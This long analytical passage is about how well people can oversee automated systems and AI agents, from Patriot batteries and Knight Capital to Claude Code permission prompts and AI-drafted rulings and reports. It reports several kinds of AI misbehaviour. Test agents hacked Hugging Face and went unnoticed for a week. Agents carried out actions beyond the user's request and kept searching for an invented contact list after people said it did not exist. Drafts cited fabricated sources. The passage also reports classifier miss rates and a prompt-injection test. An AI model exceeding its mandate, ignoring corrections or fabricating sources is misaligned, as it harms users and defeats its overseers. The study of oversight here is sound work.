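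Crews have good reason to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. A class presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes. In its estimates, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while wrongly shooting down a friendly aircraft would lead to fewer than ten. Hawley thought the ballistic missile process was too complex and too short for a person to approve each step.

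During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a radar-homing missile, and a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order launched an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile where the track had been, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

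An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could in theory have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. He wrote that the crews had followed rote drills and trusted the system, as they were trained to do. The Army had cut both training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper that automatic mode would cause trouble. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

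The conditions in Iraq also made mistakes likely. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, and with possibly millions of sightings, even a tiny failure rate could be disastrous. The board wanted operators to have more control and returning aircraft to have safe corridors.

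The board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But the Air Force nearly disabled the system afterwards by barring units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought missiles often arrive too fast for that to be practical. The rule did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also recommended manual operation. Hawley accepted that a mass attack would overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

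### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading moves faster still. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital received 212 small customer orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

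Nobody could have approved those trades one by one. Knight's staff were on the loop, but they took 45 minutes to stop the router. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) describes dozens of error messages that the firm ignored before the faulty orders began. Once trading started, staff trying to fix the router made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working. At the average rate of loss, ten minutes spent finding the cause cost about $100 million.

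The SEC already had a rule that might have prevented this, the market access rule of 2010, and the penalty against Knight was the first under it (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that brokers must have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and against orders that exceed preset limits on credit and capital. Such a limit works as fast as the router. Nobody has to diagnose the problem first, because the limit blocks any order that would take the firm past it, whether a person or a fault produced the order.

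The American rule did not require a kill switch, which stops all of a firm's trading at once. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. A kill switch shortens the time a person needs to act, but someone still has to notice the fault and be willing to halt trading before knowing what is wrong.

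### Twenty seconds for a target

The speed of missiles and stock trading limits how long people have to review a decision, but an army can usually choose how long to spend on each name on a target list. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an April 2024 report for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, claimed that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Conversation.

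The often-repeated figure of 20 seconds comes from one source, quoted in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), who described normally spending about that long on each target early in the war, just to make sure the person was male. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man wrongly identified as a fighter. According to Ynetnews, sources also said the army had approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90% accurate. If that rate held for the 37,000 alleged targets in the Guardian's account, which UPI (2024) cites, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

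The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives the military could attack. It said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm from each strike.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender was, but they also differ partly because the army described its rules and the sources described what some officers did. If an army requires an independent examination and an officer spends 20 seconds on it, that would be a plain case of nominal oversight. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems, but judges that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human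 Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

We therefore know that the army used a computer system to combine intelligence on suspected fighters, and that its stated rules required a person to check each target. Nobody outside the army knows how many strikes followed a 20-second check, or how many errors the checks caught. Even so, the sources' explanation for the haste is plausible. Ynetnews quoted one officer who described constant pressure to provide more targets. A single officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

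### Maven's thousand recommendations an hour

The United States has built its own targeting software on a larger scale. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The project has since become the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system combines satellite, drone and other intelligence, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for them. NATO acquired a version in March 2025. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

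The clearest figures on Maven's speed come from officials who support the system. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports an admiral's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also reports that about 20 people in one Army corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If those 20 had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The figures describe different settings, so this calculation only illustrates what the advertised speed would mean for a reviewer.

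The US military used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. At that pace, twenty people working ten hours a day would have 24 to 40 minutes per target. Substantive review was possible if enough qualified people were doing it. The Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio* reports that Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

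A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised the question of whether AI had contributed. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's view is an outside opinion and does not establish the cause.

The evidence on Maven's earlier years is slightly better, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the software. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia when the military was first experimenting with AI there. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could account for the increase. But those who claim that faster targeting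 is more careful should have to prove it, and they have not published figures that would support the claim.

Some of Maven's output may already reach commanders without a person having handled it. SoylentNews reports that the admiral said the system would start sending them "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. The plan covers intelligence, not strikes, and under American law authorising targets is a job for government officials. Still, an official who approves a strike based on such a report may be the first person to examine the evidence.

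### A week late

The longest delay between act and discovery came when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that much of the work took 13 hours. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

Hugging Face had contained the threat by then. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, relies mainly on unnamed sources. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* that staff found the evidence in logs on 18 and 19 July, and that the many tests running at once had made monitoring hard. OpenAI later acknowledged that earlier signals could have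 prompted a faster response.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests at any time, but nobody noticed soon enough to protect Hugging Face. The logs were useful only for explaining afterward what had happened.

### Deciding in advance

The cases differ in who set the deadline, which affects what an organisation can do about it.

| Case | Speed of the system | Speed of the people | What set the deadline |
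|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Minutes from an enemy launch to impact | Too slow to approve every shot in a mass attack | The incoming missile |
| Knight Capital | About 1,500 trades a second | 45 minutes to stop the router | The firm's own automated trading |
| Lavender | Tens of thousands of names | About 20 seconds a name, by one source's account | Demand for targets |
| Maven | Up to 1,000 recommendations an hour | Not disclosed | The planned pace of strikes |
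| OpenAI's agents | Much of the intrusion in 13 hours | A week from its end to discovery | The number and speed of the tests |

Only the Patriot crews faced a deadline that their own side could not extend. An army that needs half an hour to check a target can limit targets to the number its reviewers can handle, and a laboratory can run fewer tests at once. Both would lose speed, and commanders may answer that some targets move before a long check is finished. That is a good reason to review those targets quickly, but it does little to justify rushing the others.

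Where slowing the system down is impossible or has too many drawbacks, people can decide beforehand what it may do. They can set a limit, such as the most money a router may commit, or a zone, such as a corridor in which a battery may not fire. They can also make the system stop automatically when a measurement passes a threshold. The American directive on autonomous weapons takes this approach by requiring them to stay within the time and area their commander intended.

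When people make decisions in advance, they still use their judgement about goals and acceptable risks, and probably judge better. The people who draw a safe corridor have days to consult pilots, study past errors and argue, while the operator in the missile-defence example has at most 90 seconds. The planners can also test their rule against old cases, and someone can be held responsible for it.

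People who supervise through preset limits give up judgement about the particular case. A limit can respond only to something the machine measures. A damaged friendly aircraft that strays outside its corridor loses its protection, and an enemy who learns where the corridor runs can use it. A trading limit set for normal days may block a legitimate order on an unusual one. Raising the limit each time this happens would eventually leave it too high to stop anything.

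Automatic stops also need a safe state to stop in. A trading firm that halts its router loses some business, but an air-defense battery that shuts down during an attack leaves the people behind it undefended, so a stop that protects friendly aircraft may lead to deaths elsewhere. Someone has to weigh those risks before the attack, because the crew will have no time during it.

People can also defeat a limit without meaning to. Keeping Patriot's launchers on standby was a limit, but an officer lifted it without realising what the system would do next. Knight was already subject to a rule requiring preset limits when it made its loss, but the SEC found that its safeguards were inadequate and that it had not properly reviewed whether they worked. An inspector can at least test a trading limit in an afternoon by sending a dummy order that it should block, whereas finding out whether an operator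 would notice a rare error may mean waiting months for one.

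## Can people supervise AI agents by approving their actions?

Unlike an air-defence crew, someone using an AI agent can usually make the machine wait. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. For example, a coding agent fixing a login page reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

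The software around the model carries out the actions that the model chooses, so it can stop before any of them and ask the user for approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This permission prompt put the user in the loop, like the clerk in the invented benefits office, but under better conditions, because the user had chosen the task, could read the command and didn't have to justify a refusal to a supervisor.

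### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). By August the figure was 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code proposed.

Neither rate measures how many errors users caught, and the gap between commands and plans may partly reflect users' preferences. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, so people can reject an error-free plan because they want something else. Still, people can judge a plan without deciphering technical text, and they only have to do so occasionally.

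Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Under these rules, one careless approval can keep applying to later actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners said they considered an action's risk, scope and fit with the task, but how closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure. The researchers warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

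### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

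The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of the classifier behind its "auto mode", which decides on actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
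| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through, where a second check would have been most useful.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the timing, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why about five in six of the testers who saw the command early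 approved it.

Those testers had little to lose. The code was unfamiliar and not their own, and they could reasonably have assumed that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. A developer has more reason to stop a command that would delete her own company's database. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the figure could be too high or too low for real work.

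The dangerous commands were also obvious examples of what the classifier is meant to block. It did somewhat worse on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. The version described in March missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so human review had worked in those cases.

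Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in them. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary one. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, every 100,000 sessions would include 63 flagged sessions with such an action under manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

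Anthropic sells the tool whose safety it is assessing, and it benefits if users interrupt the agent less. But it commissioned outside tests from Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, which tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against the same models without the classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier added.

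### Would other people do better?

The nearest independent test used different people and milder errors, so it is not a replication. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry were asked to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

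People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. A second group had a model that let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and blocked about 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, then said yes when asked. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

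The first group did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and the task took only a couple of minutes. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. People with standing rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan added some later participants to that group without random assignment.

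People do react when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily caught defects that made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. A dangerous command in a permission prompt is like a defect that passes the checks, because nothing has failed yet and only the wording distinguishes it from the many safe commands before it.

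### Reviewing the finished work

Programmers have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes when they review its code. They normally submit each change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

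Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

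One interpretation is that review remained effective. If their work had been failing in use, developers would have had to reverse more of it, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author and took about 20% longer to merge once review had begun, so reviewers were not simply approving them. The share of changes examined by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%, and these reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch.

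The other possible interpretation is that human review became less thorough and nobody noticed the harm. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

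Human review comments have measurably declined, but it is not known whether the missing ones used to prevent errors. A flat merge rate can't settle this, because a change that nobody examined merges as easily as a sound one. The number of reversals includes only faults that somebody noticed, and He and colleagues point out that this count misses incidents, hidden defects and code that later proves hard to maintain. The company could find out by carefully rechecking a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed.

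Other organisations show a similar drift, though some of it may be deliberate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for AI-written pull requests. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them, but among the heaviest users of agents the review rate fell below 30%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects which merged agents' changes without review did so far more often for tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%), which suggests they were saving attention for riskier work.

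### When supervision wears out the supervisor

Approval fatigue and lost skill are part of a larger argument by Mitchell and colleagues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who are tired or out of practice start to approve whatever sounds fluent or passes the tests. If developers then treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the agent's next version may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easier to approve, even if no developer intends this.

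The last step is a hypothesis, and the paper gives no example of it happening. The evidence for the earlier steps is uneven. Anthropic's testers may have been tired, which rest would cure. Lost skill takes longer to recover, but the evidence of skill loss from using agents comes mainly from people's own accounts. For example, one participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding skills were getting rusty.

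Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. Claude Code's users did adapt in a sense, by writing rules that stopped the approval prompts. These rules saved their attention but didn't help them notice errors.

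Even a supervisor who never tires can run out of time when overseeing several agents. If one agent makes 20 requests an hour and the user spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes ten minutes of every hour. Six agents would take the whole hour. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation" and say it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong. They suggest that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer and pause low-priority agents when requests exceed it. Organisations that do this lose some of the speed they adopted agents for.

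More reviewers would not solve every problem, because actions that are harmless on their own can combine into an error. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event in 2025 when one invented a list of 93 contacts. Another looked for the list and created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Someone approving each action would have had no reason to stop an agent from creating an empty file.

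### Automated approval

Auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier that checks riskier actions. Claude Code can read files and edit those within the project without a check, because the user can undo these edits. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue it into approving an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

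The case for using a classifier is strong where people would otherwise approve actions without paying attention. It isn't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's March tests it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" compared with a careful reviewer. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

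Someone still has to check the classifier. Anthropic builds both the agent and the classifier, and the version it described in March ran on one of its own Claude models, so the two may miss the same problems. The company let Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, attack the system. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In one test in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), adding a second automated reviewer prevented only one wrong approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests.

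Ordinary users can't run such tests. They have a smaller but more demanding job, which is to state the task precisely, judge the plan and decide what the agent may never do. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, users must also take over when the machine gets stuck, even though they may not have been watching it for hours.

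Much of the remaining checking moves to the finished work, and Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If their reviewers are as stretched as those He and colleagues studied, automated approval relieves overloaded approvers but adds to the load on overloaded code reviewers. Code review also happens too late to stop an agent from deleting a database or leaking a password.

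Auto mode became Claude Code's default for individual and team subscribers in August. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that, from the following week, it would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's published test data come only from Claude Code. Unlike a changed file, which a programmer can often restore, a message can't be taken back once other people have read it. Approval prompts would not reliably prevent unwanted messages either. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

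## What does a signature mean on AI-drafted reports, rulings and laws?

The user of a coding agent approves one command or plan at a time, while a judge, minister or consultant who signs an AI-drafted document approves hundreds of statements at once, along with the reasoning that connects them and the choice of what to leave out. A language model can write such a document in minutes, but checking it can take as long as writing it would have, depending on the kind of error.

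| Possible error | What someone must do to find it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A citation of a source that does not exist | Look it up | Minutes |
| A real source that does not support the claim | Read the source | Much less than writing the document |
| A wrong premise | Work out the answer from the evidence | Often about as long as writing it |
| A missing source or argument | Search everything the draft leaves out | As long as writing it, or longer |

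Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that US agencies should not use a model where checking its output would take about as much effort as doing the work. For example, an agency lawyer can read one judgment and decide whether a model was right that a new rule complies with it, but would find it much harder to confirm that the rule complies with every relevant judgment.

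### The police analyst's dilemma

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing, that many of the tasks proposed for general-purpose AI are of this kind. They use "general-purpose AI" to mean systems built on language models, which will attempt any task a person can describe. They compare these with narrow tools, such as face-matching software. A narrow tool produces a score with a known error rate, and an officer adds information the software lacks, such as that the suspect was in custody that day, without having to repeat the software's work.

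A model that summarises a case file does analysis that the officer would otherwise do. To find an error in the summary, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, and so not need the summary, or do the work that the model was supposed to save.

Suppose a police analyst takes ten hours to summarise 210 documents, spending seven on reading and three on writing. A model produces the summary in minutes, but the analyst still has to read the documents to learn what it left out, so the model saves at most three hours. If the police force expects to save nine hours, the analyst has one hour left, enough to read 30 documents. Relins and Birks therefore call it "incoherent" to promise both the full time saving and the full check.

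This is a strong argument against the largest promised savings, but smaller savings are still possible. The analyst who saves three hours still checks the work, and some tasks are much quicker to check than to do. Relins and Birks themselves used two AI systems to copy-edit their paper and criticise its argument, then reviewed every change, though this is easier for authors, who already know what they meant. They also judge narrow tools generously, since reviewers often fail to correct simple scores and flags too.

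An office could also test the model instead of rechecking every document. Ascher suggests having a model summarise the public comments on past regulations and comparing its summaries with the agency's own. Relins and Birks doubt that tests prove much, because a summary has no single right answer and can mislead even if each statement in it is true. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have developed suitable tests. Ascher's comparison would at least show how often a model omitted a comment that officials had considered important.

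### Two court orders

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal court in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix. Bloomberg Law reported that it contained made-up quotations from court cases. He withdrew the opinion after defence lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. In a letter, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that his chambers had released an early draft by mistake.

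On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool. The errors in the two rulings included misquotations and references to people who were not parties to the cases, FedScoop reported. The defendants asked Wingate to correct his order, and he replaced it on 23 July.

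Both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both said the drafts had skipped the several rounds of review that were normal in their chambers. By their accounts, the errors remained because the drafts were not fully reviewed, not because reviewers overlooked them. A reader could not have known this from the signatures.

Neals had already told staff verbally not to use generative AI in research and drafting, and has now put the ban in writing. Wingate (2025) requires a second clerk to review each draft and has printed copies of all cited cases attached to the final version. These checks would expose an invented case immediately, but not a relevant case the draft omitted. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors think courts would gain more by using the technology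 than by banning it.

The judges also removed the faulty versions from the public record so that nobody would rely on them. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, had asked them to restore the originals and preserve the history of each case. Wingate declined, although a copy of his order remains attached to a later motion.

### A consultant's assurance

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check the software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which had cancelled jobseekers' payments without the human decision the law required. Deloitte issued a formal statement of assurance and a final report in the firm's name. The department published the report in July 2025, and neither it nor Deloitte had noticed that some of the sources cited did not exist.

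Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, did notice the errors and alerted journalists, according to Fortune (2025). A journalist then asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about them, according to letters it released (2025). The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. The report also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, a critic of Robodebt, and used it to support a point about software design. Fortune also reported a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

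Deloitte acknowledged that staff had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. The department demanded the last instalment back, and Deloitte repaid more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

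Deloitte corrected the citations and said its findings had not changed. That may be true, since much of the work concerned computer code. But if the findings stayed the same without the original sources, those sources had not supported them as the footnotes implied.

### An ordinance nobody opposed

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt for an ordinance to stop the city charging people for stolen water meters. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that he submitted the text to his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them that ChatGPT had written it. The council passed it unanimously and the mayor approved it. Rosário then revealed its origin, saying the council would not have voted on the proposal if he had done so earlier.

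Rosário learned only from the council's drafting office that the first draft was incomplete because ChatGPT had reached its length limit, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT had also added an exemption from water bills until the city replaced the meter. He had not thought of this, but he liked it and kept it.

The councillors could judge the ordinance without knowing who or what had written it, because it had eight articles on a familiar subject. Rosário argued that councillors often copy laws from other cities anyway, and nobody reported a legal error in the ordinance. But the unanimous vote doesn't show how carefully they read it, and a councillor who assumes a colleague has thought through each clause may read less carefully.

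Known cases are a poor guide to how often signers miss errors. The court orders and the Deloitte report came to light because someone outside had the knowledge and a reason to check, and because it is easy to prove that a source was invented. A plausible analysis with a wrong premise would be much harder to expose, and few people would report on it.

### Plans to draft rules with AI

Some governments want to draft far more this way. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's rules cover subjects including aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Its general counsel said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days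 of the initial idea. He wanted rules that were "good enough", according to meeting notes.

At a demonstration in December, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. If that meant hours of work, staff who now spend 1,000 hours on a rule would have 100 to 200 to write what the model could not and check everything else. The sample Gemini produced looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The presenter said staff would catch the model's mistakes, and one employee took this to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". The department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule.

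Proofreading an AI-drafted rule may not be enough to satisfy a court. Ascher explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that an agency must justify a final rule in detail and that judges can strike it down for factual or logical errors. The agency must also respond to significant public comments, so a summary that omits one could lead a court to strike down the rule. Former officials have warned that courts may overturn rules for which agencies used AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

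The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to write and revise laws, and set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). It hopes to issue laws up to 70% faster. But if drafting takes half the time needed to issue a law, even instant drafts would save only 50%, and the rest would have to come from shorter consultation, checking or debate. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* notes that other countries also use AI to write legislation.

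Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the United Arab Emirates cabinet, said in January 2026 that responsibility "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)). A government white paper likewise treats AI as an assistant and leaves final authority to human judgement, according to Nandkeolyar in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*. These assurances establish who is answerable for a law but not who checks it, because a minister can hold final authority over a law without having time to examine it.

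The UAE wants to give software more independence in public services, with AI agents handling half of federal services and operations within two years. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that a central system will log what the agents do, and that people and other AI systems will audit them continuously. The minister for AI said the government had ruled out about 30% of services because mistakes there would be too risky.

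### Haven't officials always signed other people's work?

Ministers sign briefings they didn't write, and judges sign opinions drafted by clerks. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American company executives certify that they have reviewed the financial report, that it is accurate as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. The law doesn't expect them to add up the invoices themselves. Ascher makes a similar point about government, where senior officials have always had to delegate to fallible subordinates. If those signatures are acceptable, it is hard to see why a signature on a model's draft should not be.

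Signers have never repeated all the work, but they have usually had reasons to rely on the person who did it. A clerk has a reputation and a career to protect, and so a strong reason not to invent a case. Judges Neals and Wingate both took action over the conduct of the staff member involved, which they could not do with ChatGPT or Perplexity. A software company may owe a client money when its product fails, but that doesn't give the program a reason to be careful.

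A judge also learns over months which tasks a clerk does well. A well-argued memo is some evidence that the clerk has read the cases, whereas a language model writes fluently whether or not it is right. Software could have an advantage, because an office can test a model on a thousand old files before relying on it, which it can't do with a new clerk. But the office would have to run those tests, and repeat them when the supplier changes the model.

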